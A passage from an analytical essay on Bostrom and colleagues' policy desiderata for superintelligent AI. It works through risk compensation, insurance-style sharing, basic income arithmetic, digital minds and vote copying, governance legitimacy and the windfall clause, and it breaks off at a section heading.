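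Most of the goals therefore seem to predate the formal method. The notation clarifies what kind of claim the authors were making, but they did not derive the goals from it and never specified f for any of the four efficiency goals.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that concrete policy options would need additional work, and they wrote again in the later abstract that developing options to meet their "abstractly formulated desiderata will require further work". They expected that proposals would have to be tailored to particular actors, who differ in resources, political constraints and preferences. The closest they came to this in the efficiency section was a footnote on preventing coordination failures. They advised scholars and philanthropists to study global governance and the possibility of world government, policymakers to practise on the coordination problems they already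 have, and international forums to discuss hypothetical ones. They did not specify an institution, a budget or a deadline.

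## Allocation: why everyone should get a share

The efficiency goals leave open who would get the gains, which Bostrom and colleagues considered next. They doubted that a short section of a paper could add much to centuries of argument about wealth, status and power, so they asked only what superintelligence would change. They identified four circumstances. Building superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who have nothing to do with it. It could shift wealth and power far more than ordinary economic change does. Nobody knows for sure who would end up better off. And the gains could be so large that generosity would cost the rich almost nothing.

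They drew three goals from this. Universal benefit is based on the risk, and means that everyone who bears it gets some share of the gains. Epsilon-magnanimity is based on the size of the gains (epsilon is the usual mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity). It means that society satisfies a wide range of values once doing so takes only a minute fraction of its resources, provided that people object to those values mainly because of the resources required. Continuity is based on the reshuffling and the uncertainty about winners. It means that institutions stay stable enough for people to make agreements and keep safety nets, and wealth and power do not shift more than necessary.

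### The girl in Azerbaijan

Bostrom and colleagues imagined a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If a laboratory thousands of miles away builds superintelligence and it destroys humanity, she dies with everybody else. Their argument for giving her a share has two premises:

1. Building superintelligence exposes every living person to some risk of death, whether or not they take part or agree to it.
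2. Fairness requires that people who bear part of a risk also get a commensurate part of the benefits if things turn out well.
3. So the girl, like everyone else, should get a share.

The first premise is factual, and if the risk were negligible the girl would lose this claim. The second has force only for people who care about fairness, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged. It also supports more than their goal of universal benefit, which requires only that everyone get "some share", even a penny. A "commensurate" share would depend on the size of the risk.

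Ordinary liability law can't help her, because it compensates people after the harm, and after an extinction nobody is left to pay or to collect. Any payment has to go to people who faced the risk and survived it. Bostrom and colleagues generalised this beyond AI into a Risk Compensation Principle. Under it, policymakers should consider compensating people for risks that other people's activities impose on them, especially when full compensation after the harm is impossible or unlikely, for example because the victim would be dead or the culprit bankrupt.

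They also warned against applying the principle too strictly. Suppose a company earns $50 million from a vaccine that does strangers $1 billion of good and exposes them to risks worth $100 million. If the company must pay for the risks but collects nothing for the good it does strangers, it will drop the vaccine, leaving everybody worse off.

### What would compensate her

Economists put a price on small risks of death with the value of a statistical life. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) describes it as people's willingness to exchange their own income for a lower risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would give up $100 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life among them is $1 million.

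*Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimates the value of a statistical life in 189 countries by scaling the American value of $9.631 million in proportion to average income. The estimate for Azerbaijan, where average income was $6,560 in 2015, is $1.129 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $11,290, or about 21 months of average income. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does a similar calculation for Americans, valuing each life at $10 million, and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head.

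A token gift would not compensate someone who bears the risk, since a dollar a year for 40 years makes up for a risk of only about 1 in 28,000. But a small share of a much larger economy could be enough. Paying everybody alive 21 months of their present income would take about 1.7 years of present world output. If output had grown 50-fold, that would be about 3.4% of a single year's output.

These estimates are uncertain. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, a review by an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew on nearly 3,900 estimates from 49 countries, and most of its results support scaling the value of a statistical life roughly in proportion to income. If the value instead rose half as fast as income, as it seems to do within the United States, the girl's figure would be about $3.2 million. If it rose twice as fast, the figure would be about $130,000. Robinson and colleagues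 caution that researchers know less about how people in poorer countries value risks of death. Estimates from adults' job choices are also an odd basis for valuing a child's life.

Scaling payments by income also fits poorly with an argument that starts from fairness. For the same 1% risk, an American would get $96,310, more than eight times as much as the girl, and somebody in Burundi would get $450. The measure is based on what people would pay, and poor people can't pay much. Paying everyone at the American rate would cost six to seven years of present world output, or about 13% of one year's output in an economy 50 times as large.

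The larger difficulty is that the value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, often from workers who accept a slightly more dangerous job for slightly more pay, and multiplying it up to large risks gives absurd answers. If the girl's adult income rose from $6,560 to $40,000 for 40 years, she would gain about $1.3 million. That is more than the value of her statistical life, so simple multiplication would imply that she should accept certain death in exchange.

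In a better model, extra money matters less as she gets richer. Let *c* be her yearly income as a multiple of $6,560, let a year of life be worth 5.3 − 1/*c*, and let death be worth zero. For small risks over 40 remaining years, this model also gives $1.129 million. A year of her present life is worth 4.3 and a year on $40,000 is worth 5.14, so she should accept a risk of death of up to about 16% to get the higher income. Even with unlimited wealth, a year is worth only 5.3, so no amount of money could compensate her for a risk above 19%.

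The answer depends heavily on how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. In SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, an article from a Stanford economics institute, Jones described a model in which satisfaction keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption. People in that model would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption. Jones found that people are far more cautious when a standard measure of risk aversion is 2 or more, and it is exactly 2 in the formula for the girl.

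She might also prefer that developers spend the money on making the risk smaller. Jones estimated that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and that spending 5% of output a year on reducing AI's catastrophic risks could be justified if the spending worked. It makes sense to reduce the risk first and compensate people for whatever remains, because otherwise a rich developer could buy the right to be careless. The workers in the wage studies chose their jobs, but nobody asked her, and payment would not meet that complaint.

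### Insurance against losing

Uncertainty about who will win gives people a selfish reason to share. Extra wealth matters less the more one has, so most people would give up part of a possible fortune for protection against poverty. Bostrom and colleagues therefore favoured an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains.

Suppose one of ten countries, each equally likely, will end up with an income of $910,000 a head and the other nine with $10,000. Assume satisfaction is the base-10 logarithm of income, so that every tenfold rise adds one point. Without sharing, each country's expected satisfaction is 0.1 × 5.96 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2 points, the same as from a guaranteed income of about $15,700. The average income is $100,000, so the risk removes most of the gamble's value.

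| Share of the winner's gain that goes to the other nine | Winner's income | Income of the others | Guaranteed income worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $910,000 | $10,000 | $15,700 |
| 1% | $901,000 | $11,000 | $17,100 |
| 10% | $820,000 | $20,000 | $29,000 |
| 50% | $460,000 | $60,000 | $73,600 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

A promise to share just 10% nearly doubles the value of the gamble for everybody, and nobody has to be generous to sign it.

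Bostrom and colleagues thought the same reasoning applied to power. Most people would much rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. A good scheme would therefore leave people in control of their own lives and immediate circumstances, perhaps through inalienable rights. They cited human rights treaties that almost every country has ratified as evidence of wide agreement. They noted that the exceptions include China for the covenant on civil and political rights and the United States for the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

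### How much ignorance is left in 2026

Even in the 2018 version, Bostrom and colleagues conceded that some locations seemed less probable than others. As of 2026, a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, are the obvious candidates to lead. Much uncertainty remains about which of those companies, and which of the two countries, will benefit most. A leading company can be overtaken, and profits could go to chip makers or customers rather than to whoever builds the best system.

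Insurance can work even when the odds are uneven. If one of the ten countries in the example had a 60% chance of winning, it would value the gamble at about $150,000 with no sharing and about $204,000 with a promise to share half. It would refuse to share everything equally, because that would leave it with $100,000. It would refuse to share anything at all only if its chance passed 91%. So a strong favourite should still want some insurance, and the leading developers in 2026 have selfish reasons to promise to share with each other.

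They have no such reason to include Azerbaijan. An insurance pool works because each member might have to pay in, and a country with almost no chance of winning brings almost nothing to the pool. As the list of possible winners gets shorter, self-interest supports a deal among fewer people. The girl's country then has little to bargain with, so her claim rests on the risk she bears.

Bostrom and colleagues presented their veil of ignorance as an extension of a thought experiment by philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles for society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls's version would still include someone who has learned from news about AI companies that she is likely to gain, because its ignorance is imaginary. But that version appeals to people who already accept Rawls's idea of fairness, and it no longer gives selfish people a reason to agree.

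### Concentration and permutation

Bostrom and colleagues distinguished two ways the distribution of wealth and power might change. Concentration makes it more unequal, while permutation makes a person's future rank depend less on their present rank. If three people have incomes of 10, 20 and 70, a change to 1, 2 and 97 is concentration and a change to 70, 10 and 20 is permutation. They claimed that extreme cases were more likely with superintelligence than without it, but didn't claim that either was likely.

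Two of their reasons, the shift of income from wages to capital and the dominance that an early lead could bring, point to a concentration of wealth and power. They added that rapid change could ruin people whose skills and investments suddenly lost their value, while others made lucky bets. Automated police and surveillance systems could also let a regime survive without the support of the wider elite or the public, so its members could keep more of the country's output.

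Owning a little of everything would protect investors only partly. Nobody can buy shares in a secret start-up, and a country that has built its economy around one industry can't switch in a year. By the time a new kind of asset is clearly valuable, much of its growth may be over. Even the richest investor, with a perfectly balanced portfolio, could be overtaken by someone who bet everything on the right company.

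Continuity is the goal of keeping such shifts from being "unnecessarily large". Imagine that everybody puts their name and position into an urn and draws somebody else's at random. In a world with an average income of about $14,000, a person who lives on $700 a year would, on average, draw an income about 20 times higher. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that altruists who want to help the poor usually want less inequality, rather than a few poor people swapping places with the rich. This is a fair account of what altruists want, but it gives the poor person no reason to oppose the draw, so continuity is a shared goal mostly among people with something to lose.

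Continuity still allows large-scale redistribution. If everyone receives a payment of 40, incomes of 1, 10 and 100 become 41, 50 and 140. Everyone keeps their rank, and the ratio of the highest income to the lowest falls from 100 to about 3.4, so the payment causes neither concentration nor permutation.

### A basic income from 5% of output

"Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI" calls the prospect of enormous wealth "cornucopia" and illustrates it with a basic income. If 5% of world output were to give every person $40,000 a year, the payments to 7.6 billion people would total $304 trillion, and world output would have to be about $6,000 trillion. In 2017 it was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The economy would therefore have to grow 50-fold to 75-fold.

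In 2026 the world has about 8.3 billion people and an annual output of roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, or $210 trillion at purchasing power parity. American prices have risen by about a third since 2017, so it takes about $53,000 to buy what $40,000 bought then.

| | 2017 output | 2026 output | 2026 output, payment adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment per person | $40,000 | $40,000 | $53,000 |
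| Total cost | $304 trillion | $332 trillion | $440 trillion |
| World output needed | $6.1 quadrillion | $6.6 quadrillion | $8.8 quadrillion |
| Growth needed, market exchange rates | 75-fold | 55-fold | 73-fold |
| Growth needed, purchasing power parity | 48-fold | 32-fold | 42-fold |

Inflation is the main reason the target looks much closer in current dollars. After nine years of ordinary growth, the world economy must still double between five and a little over six times to reach it. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has estimated that the economy could double every year or even every month once people can run digital emulations of human brains, and six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

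Today, paying everyone $40,000 a year would cost almost three times world output, so no tax could fund it. Distributing 5% of output would give each person only about $720 a year. Bostrom and colleagues argued that growth would strengthen the case for a basic income, because a smaller share of output would buy much larger benefits. People would also worry less about recipients giving up their jobs if machines did most of the work.

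The paper's calculation has gaps. It describes a package of $40,000 a year plus futuristic healthcare and entertainment, but it calculates only the cash. It justifies the 5% figure as half the average giving rate of the ten richest Americans, but what ten people choose to give away is a poor guide to whether whole countries would give up 5% of their output. And $40,000 might not buy what it buys now. Machines could make food and medicine very cheap, but they wouldn't increase the supply of land in central London.

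### From nothing to something

Bostrom and colleagues thought that in a very rich world, guaranteeing a little generosity would matter far more than increasing it. If a state grew so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everybody in the world an excellent life, the most important thing would be that it gave something. Whether it gave 0.1%, 1% or 10% might not matter much.

Suppose the state produces $100 quadrillion a year and 8 billion people elsewhere live on $1,000 each. Giving them 0.1% of that output would raise their incomes to $13,500, 1% to $126,000, and 10% to about $1.25 million. If value approaches a ceiling as income rises, as in the kind of utility function that fitted the girl in Azerbaijan, going from 0% to 0.1% does about 130 times as much good as going from 1% to 10%.

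This depends on the ceiling. With the logarithmic function from the insurance example, only proportional changes in income count. The step from 0% to 0.1% multiplies incomes by 13.5 and the step from 1% to 10% multiplies them by about 10, so the two are almost equally good. Someone with this function would even prefer a coin toss between 10% and nothing to a guaranteed 0.1%, which is the opposite of the paper's recommendation. The recommendation therefore holds only for what the paper calls resource-satiable values, which a modest amount of resources can almost completely satisfy. Examples are freedom from hunger and protection from most diseases. The wish to have as many happy people as possible is not resource-satiable, because it can absorb any amount of resources.

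When a value is satiable, a weak preference for it can have the same effect as a strong one. In the factory-farming example, a planner who cares even slightly about animals will restrict the practice once society is rich enough, though a more committed planner would do so earlier. Good meat substitutes might remove the conflict.

Bostrom and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting such a future. Many people now have modest wishes that go unmet only because resources are scarce, and they would prefer that future. Powerful people who are unsure which moral views are right could satisfy several of them using few resources. Anyone who wants to be generous, or at least "to not be a complete jerk", has a reason to make sure it happens.

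### What a guaranteed floor leaves out

Everyone could receive a basic income of $40,000 a year in a world that was still extremely unequal. If these payments took 5% of world output, average output per person would be $800,000. If a million people shared the other 95% equally, each would receive more than $6 billion a year, over 150,000 times the basic income.

People have long argued about whether this is bad in itself, but it also threatens the payments. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so today even a harsh government depends on many people's cooperation. If machines did the work and the policing, people who lived on the basic income would have no labour to withhold, and the owners could cut the 5% whenever they liked.

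Bostrom and colleagues had partial answers in the goal of continuity and in their argument for spreading power. But power over one's own life differs from a say in collective decisions. Society can give everyone power over their own life, and a richer society can give more of it. A say in decisions depends on how much influence other people have, so a person with a tiny fraction of the votes is always outvoted, however much wealth there is. The paper's wording that concentration should not be "unnecessarily large" is too weak to guarantee everyone a meaningful say, because someone could always argue that a particular concentration was necessary. The goal of conditional stabilization could even be used as a reason.

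Wealth also can't settle disputes that one side can win only if the other loses. Two religions may want the same hilltop for a temple, or one group may want to ban a practice that another considers sacred. Bostrom and colleagues excluded most such cases by limiting epsilon-magnanimity to values that face little objection except over their cost. This keeps the goal coherent but leaves out many of the fiercest political disagreements.

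*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, makes the later philosophical case for satisfying values that require few resources. In its example, people with ordinary ideas of a good life have the Milky Way, a minority who want to create as much happiness as possible have all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups get almost everything they want. Forethought concluded that society should try to give a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied views. Trade works much less well between groups whose values can absorb unlimited resources, since each would usually satisfy its own values better by keeping what it has. It also works badly between people who care about the same thing in incompatible ways. For example, two worshippers of different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has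 with an environmentalist.

Bargaining creates a risk that the 2018 paper did not discuss in its section on allocation. Somebody who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. Those people then lose whether they give in or refuse, and they would have been safer if nobody had known what they valued. Forethought thought that even a small fraction of resources used to carry out such threats could cancel much of the future's good, at least on moral views that count harms more heavily than benefits. It also thought that concentrated power made good bargains less likely, because a small ruling group may not include anyone who holds the right values.

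Abundance might not help at all where people's beliefs are the obstacle. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argued in *No Easy Eutopia* that a future could go well in many respects and still miss most of what it could have achieved. They listed slavery and the subjugation of women among past moral catastrophes, and blamed them on prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources. Epsilon-magnanimity assumes that a value already has at least a little support from people with some influence. Enslaved people often had no influence, and a slave-owning society with 75 times the wealth could have paid a generous basic income to every citizen and still left them out, because it did not count them as citizens.

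## Population and process: who counts and who decides

A society that counted everybody would face another difficulty if some of its members were software. Bostrom and colleagues expected that AI might come to include digital minds, systems whose interests matter for their own sake, as a person's or an animal's do. Nobody has shown that software can have such interests. If it can, its owners could add claimants to a fund almost at will, since a program takes seconds to copy.

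### Equal shares and unlimited copies

Suppose a world fund pays out $320 trillion a year in equal shares, or $40,000 for each of 8 billion humans. Suppose also that one million digital minds have the same entitlement, and that their number doubles every month.

| Months | Digital minds | Yearly payment per head | Part of the fund that reaches humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $39,995 | 99.99% |
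| 10 | 1 billion | $35,500 | 89% |
| 13 | 8.2 billion | $19,800 | 49% |
| 16 | 66 billion | $4,350 | 11% |
| 20 | 1 trillion | $303 | 0.8% |
| 30 | 1.1 quadrillion | $0.30 | 0.0007% |

The payment falls by only about a tenth over the first ten months, but by month 20 it is too small to keep a human alive. Even if the economy doubled every year and the fund grew with it, the payment that month would be only about $960.

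Copies need chips to run on, and nobody can double the world's supply of chips every month. This limits population growth less than it seems to, because an owner could run many copies slowly on one machine and each would still count as a person. A population explosion would also require somebody to want conscious systems. The forum post *Digital Minds* suggests that the designs that produce consciousness might have little commercial value, though it treats the matter as very uncertain.

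The goal of universal benefit covers people who bore the risk of the transition, so copies made years later would have no claim under it. They would still have whatever claim anyone has on the basis of need.

### Mind crime and population policy

Bostrom and colleagues set two goals for population. The first is mind crime prevention, which means that whoever governs advanced AI should avoid or minimize the "maltreatment of sentient digital minds". A mind crime is a computation that is wrong in itself, whatever its effects on the outside world, such as running a conscious mind and making it suffer. Mind crimes would be easy to overlook, because a mind inside a microprocessor can't scream or grimace, and officials aren't used to considering its welfare. Developers could commit one by accident, since training often pits many versions of a system against each other. Ten thousand copies running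 at 100 times human speed would together live through about 2,700 years of experience in a day.

An inspector might not know what to look for, because something that would hurt a human might not bother a mind that interpreted it differently. Preventing such harm could also require intrusive rules. An AI that imagined a suffering person in enough detail might create one, so the researchers thought such systems might not be able to have complete freedom of thought.

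The other goal, population policy, is for people to coordinate their choices about which beings to create, with enough foresight to avoid "unwanted Malthusian dynamics and political erosion". In a Malthusian world, population grows until the average income falls close to subsistence. Rich countries now let people have as many children as they like and support the ones whose parents can't. That works because children take years to raise, but it would collapse if even a few people could create millions of dependants in an afternoon.

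The problem would remain even if digital minds earned their own living. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns $10, its owner profits by making another. Rival owners do the same until competition pushes the wage down to about $1. Societies must therefore either restrict the creation of new minds or accept that vast numbers might work as hard as possible on the bare minimum until their owners delete them. Bostrom and colleagues preferred to restrict creation.

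One form of restriction would require anyone who creates a mind to set aside an endowment large enough to guarantee it an adequate life without further help. If that life costs $100 a year and safe investments return 5%, the endowment is $2,000. If returns later fell to 2%, the mind would have only $40 a year, and somebody would have to make up the difference. The rule prevents poverty without limiting numbers, since $1 billion would endow 500,000 minds. It would have to apply nearly everywhere, because a creator could move to a country that doesn't enforce it.

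Bostrom and colleagues would also have allowed occasional offspring without an endowment, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. At 3% growth, that would be about 250 million new people a year. One company with enough hardware could use up that allowance almost immediately, so somebody would still have to ration it.

### Votes that people can copy

Copying would threaten elections as well as budgets. Imagine a country of 10 million voters that splits 6 million to 4 million. A rich supporter of the losing side who can create 2,000,001 like-minded voters wins, until someone on the other side does the same. Bostrom and colleagues concluded that a democracy would have to accept one of three things:

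- It could deny some persons an equal vote, which would mean excluding digital minds that function and feel just like humans.
- It could limit the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote.
- It could let voting power go to those most able and willing to pay for copies, which would waste money and marginalise the poor.

They suggested inherited votes as a form of unequal voting. Whenever a voter created a new person, biological or digital, the two would split the creator's vote. Each family's total would stay constant, so nobody would gain influence by creating more people. But the rule would be hard on ordinary families. A couple with four children would have two votes among six people, a third of a vote each, while their childless neighbours kept a whole vote each. The rule would also fix the balance of power between families on the day it began, and it is unclear how it would apply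 to a mind created by a company, since companies have no votes to split.

Robin Hanson's alternative was to weight votes by speed. A thousand copies, each running at a thousandth of human speed, would together have one vote, so an owner could not gain votes by making many cheap, slow copies. But a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human would have a thousand votes, and the fastest minds would tend to be rich or have jobs that required speed.

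Limiting the creation of digital minds avoids unequal votes, but it lets whoever issues the permits shape the future electorate. A ruling party could license the minds most likely to support it. None of the remedies removes the trilemma, and the researchers did not claim otherwise.

### Minds that get more from each dollar

Even without a population explosion, an equal claim to wellbeing could leave humans with very little. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) described super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than any human can. They adapted the idea from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains more from every sacrifice than the victims lose and so poses a problem for anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing. They also described a more controversial kind of being, the super-patient, whose interests count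 for more than a human's because its moral status is higher.

Shulman and Bostrom described nine ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. Some depend mainly on energy use and speed. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind that thought a thousand times faster than we do would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Others depend on what makes a life go well. Designers could give a mind preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist, or they could remove the boredom that limits human pleasure.

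Shulman and Bostrom also thought that digital pleasure might be more intense than ours. An animal can lose all its future chances to reproduce by standing in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal improves those chances nearly as much, so evolution had more reason to produce extreme pain than extreme pleasure. Engineers designing digital minds wouldn't have to copy that imbalance.

People who reject utilitarianism would also face this difficulty, because most of them accept that states should help those in need without discrimination. If a state pays everyone equally, its money will run out as the number of copied digital minds grows. If it instead distributes money according to how much good it does, it may have to choose between a day of life for a human and a year for a digital mind.

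Shulman and Bostrom proposed a compromise, because giving everything to either humans or digital minds would be terrible for the other group. If humans kept 0.01% of resources, the outcome would be 99.99% as good as the best one by utilitarian standards, and humans might still get at least 90% of what they could have had by keeping everything.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* says the 90% claim is unexplained. The claim depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With the function that fitted the girl in Azerbaijan, where value approaches a ceiling, humans get 90% of the possible improvement once their 0.01% gives them ten times today's average income. That requires an economy 100,000 times its present size. With the logarithmic function from the insurance example, the economy would have to be 10⁴⁰ times its present size, which is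 absurdly large. The compromise therefore looks much better to people with modest wants than to people whose wants keep growing.

The same reader objected that large numbers don't make a mind efficient, since a billion copies that each need as much as a human and are no happier get nothing extra from each dollar. This is right, so reproductive capacity is not a reason to expect super-beneficiaries, though a large population would still have a large collective claim. The reader also doubted that a mind that never tired of one pleasure could function, and suspected that the most intense pleasure might be equally intense in every conscious being. As a test case for that suspicion, another participant suggested copying a human brain and altering it step by step to strengthen its experiences. If each step makes the experience stronger, the final version could feel more than the original. That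 seems possible, but nobody knows how to measure it.

The reader's objection about basic income matters more in practice. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people call this unfair discrimination. A state could likewise pay humans more than digital minds because humans cost more to keep alive. This defeats the argument for identical payments, but it doesn't limit the number of claimants. If a trillion minds need $100 a year each, the total is $100 trillion a year, whatever humans receive.

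Any compromise would also have to last once digital minds outnumber and outthink the humans it protects. Shulman and Bostrom suggested creating a large majority of happy digital minds that wanted to preserve it. They acknowledged that engineering consent in advance is morally problematic, and compared it to editing a child's genes to choose their loyalties. But they argued that a programmer has to give a machine some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's to chance. That answers the objection that such design interferes with nature, but an agreement is weak evidence of fairness if one side designed the other to accept it.

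### Three goals for the process

Consent could become just as unreliable among humans. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost any person or group into almost any position or deal unless they had similarly powerful AI of their own. A company that owned one might offer everybody $100 to give up all future claims on the gains from AI. If all 8 billion people signed, the company would pay $800 billion, but their signatures would not show that the deal was fair.

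The researchers proposed that consent might be valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal. To protect the person, the adviser or guardian would have to be roughly as capable as the persuader and independent of the persuader's owner. Both conditions would be hard to meet if only two or three companies could build such systems.

They also asked what would remain of political participation. People value voting partly because it brings more information into decisions and makes politicians consider more interests. A superintelligence might already have the information and be able to infer what people want without asking them. People might still value participation for its own sake, or they might come to think it perverse to vote if votes only made decisions worse. This leaves out that elections also let voters remove a ruler who serves them badly.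 Even if a machine predicted everyone's preferences perfectly, somebody would still have to check that its owner acted on them.

Bostrom and colleagues had two other worries about the process. Familiar assumptions might stop working, and events might move faster than governments. They set three goals in response:

- Some agency should govern the transition with "uncommon levels of first-principles thinking, wisdom, and technical understanding". By wisdom they meant reliably getting the most important things roughly right, and being able to change course after a mistake.
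- There should be "a capacity for rapid decision-making and decisive global implementation", or else a capacity to slow AI development enough for ordinary deliberation to keep up.
- People should be able to adapt "rules, principles, norms, and laws" to the new circumstances. For example, a life sentence that is just today might not be if medicine let the prisoner live for centuries.

Bostrom and colleagues discussed consent, participation, legitimacy and accountability at some length, but none of the three goals requires them. The agency could be "individual or collective", so a wise and technically gifted dictator who acted fast and rewrote the law when circumstances changed would satisfy all three. A government could use adaptability to strengthen protections for consent or to abolish them.

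Bostrom and Shulman's later list of proposals, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), starts from a similar belief that people can't always apply current norms to digital minds. A reader replied in *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* that the list was still too conservative and human-centred, and compared it to updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world that its concepts no longer fit. People who agree that norms must adapt can therefore still disagree widely about how much.

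### Speed against legitimacy

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack, which allows very fast decisions about human survival. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use this procedure as a warning. They argue that governments facing a grave threat tend to take emergency powers and then keep them, a pattern they call the Stomp Reflex. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions later supported mass surveillance. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when executives used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the disaster's severity and size. This evidence is weaker, because governments may use more emergency powers when a disaster is going badly in ways those measures miss.

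Approval in advance could reconcile speed with legitimacy. A legislature could decide what would count as an emergency, who could act and when the powers would expire, and an official could then act within hours. But this works only if the rules anticipate the emergency, and Bostrom and colleagues expected superintelligence to overturn the assumptions behind existing rules. The stronger the case for their goal of first-principles thinking, the less anyone can rely on prior approval.

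Their alternative, slowing development, is easier to defend because a delay leaves later decision-makers with most of their options. It still requires an authority that can make every serious developer slow down, and if the technology would have cured fatal diseases, some people will die because of the delay. But a hurried decision to slow down for a year needs less justification than a hurried decision about who will own the world's wealth.

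### Critics of the research community

Cremer and Kemp's broader complaint is about who gets to give this kind of advice. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of what they call the techno-utopian approach, and they count *Superintelligence* among its texts. The approach combines the hope that people will become something better than human with the views that morality requires as much total wellbeing as possible and that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. They think few people in the world hold this combination of views. They add that the field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that billionaires provide much of its money. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, give a similar account of the field's first wave.

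Some of their evidence is weak. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs, but philosophers don't represent the public. They also cite a 2007 survey in which 90% of the members of a transhumanist association were men, which is poor evidence about researchers at Oxford. Their evidence on geography and funding is stronger.

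Some of the criticism came from inside FHI, which the 2021 version by Cremer and Kemp listed as Cremer's institution. In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish and whether funders would turn against them. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and overlaps heavily with this field. The post gives only one side of those disputes, but if researchers fear for their funding, the published debate probably contains fewer objections than people have.

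Defenders replied that every field attracts people with particular values. Longtermists dominate a small area of research and are almost absent from many larger ones, which could be a useful division of labour. Others answered that the comparison with other fields fails because existential risk concerns everybody. Another reply was that democratic control of research money would leave too little for unpopular ideas and neglected problems. That is a good argument about funding, but Cremer and Kemp mainly want policy recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and await the approval of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risk.

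They also concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. For the Oxford proposals, their criticism matters most where the researchers ask for power. Bostrom's later paper on the "vulnerable world" describes a system in which everyone might wear a tag with cameras and microphones, while officials watch and can send in police or drones. Few people would accept such a system on a philosopher's argument alone. The sharing proposals require much less trust in the researchers, because a living child's claim to compensation for a risk doesn't depend on transhumanism or on how many people might exist in a million years.

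### Who could approve a scheme for the whole world

A company can give away its own profits without anyone's permission, though it must still decide who will control the money. Approval matters far more if the payment is meant to compensate people for a risk of death. A majority cannot easily consent on behalf of a minority that would rather not take the risk, but if each of 8 billion people had a veto, nobody could ever build anything dangerous.

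The existing procedures all have serious defects. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the countries with the leading AI companies could stay out, and many of the governments that joined would never have faced a free election. A world referendum would treat people equally, but China and India together have more than a third of the world's population, and voters would need to understand a complicated scheme and trust the count.

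Cremer and Kemp's assemblies avoid some of these defects. If organisers drew 1,000 people by lot from the whole world, they would get about 175 Indians, 40 Americans and perhaps one Azerbaijani. Ordinary people would have time to question experts, and no government would choose the members. But nobody has given such a body authority over states or companies, so its approval would only be advisory. National assemblies would have more authority but a narrower outlook. Shulman and Bostrom observe that states usually give more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners, and an American assembly could deliberate well and still vote to keep the gains in the United States.

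A worldwide assembly in 2026 would also consist entirely of humans. It could promise digital minds a share or write rules that permanently subordinate them, and they would have no say. Admitting them later on equal terms would let whoever had made the most copies reopen the settlement. The people who write the first rules therefore have to decide who will count before those affected can take part. Their best safeguard is to allow later revision while preventing anyone from controlling it by making copies to gain votes.

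## The windfall clause: what a firm would owe and who would receive it

Bostrom's "windfall clause" of 2014 was a promise that a company could make without waiting for the whole world to approve. The company would pay its profits to shareholders as usual up to a very high ceiling, say $1 trillion a year, and share everything above that evenly among all human beings. Bostrom expected the promise to cost almost nothing at signing, because any given firm was extremely unlikely to earn that much.

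The idea then lay idle for about four years. In *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), a podcast interview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, O'Keefe recalled that people at FHI liked the idea but were unsure whether company law allowed it. He researched the law as an intern in the summer of 2018 and concluded that it did. He later led the full report.

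### The 2020 definition

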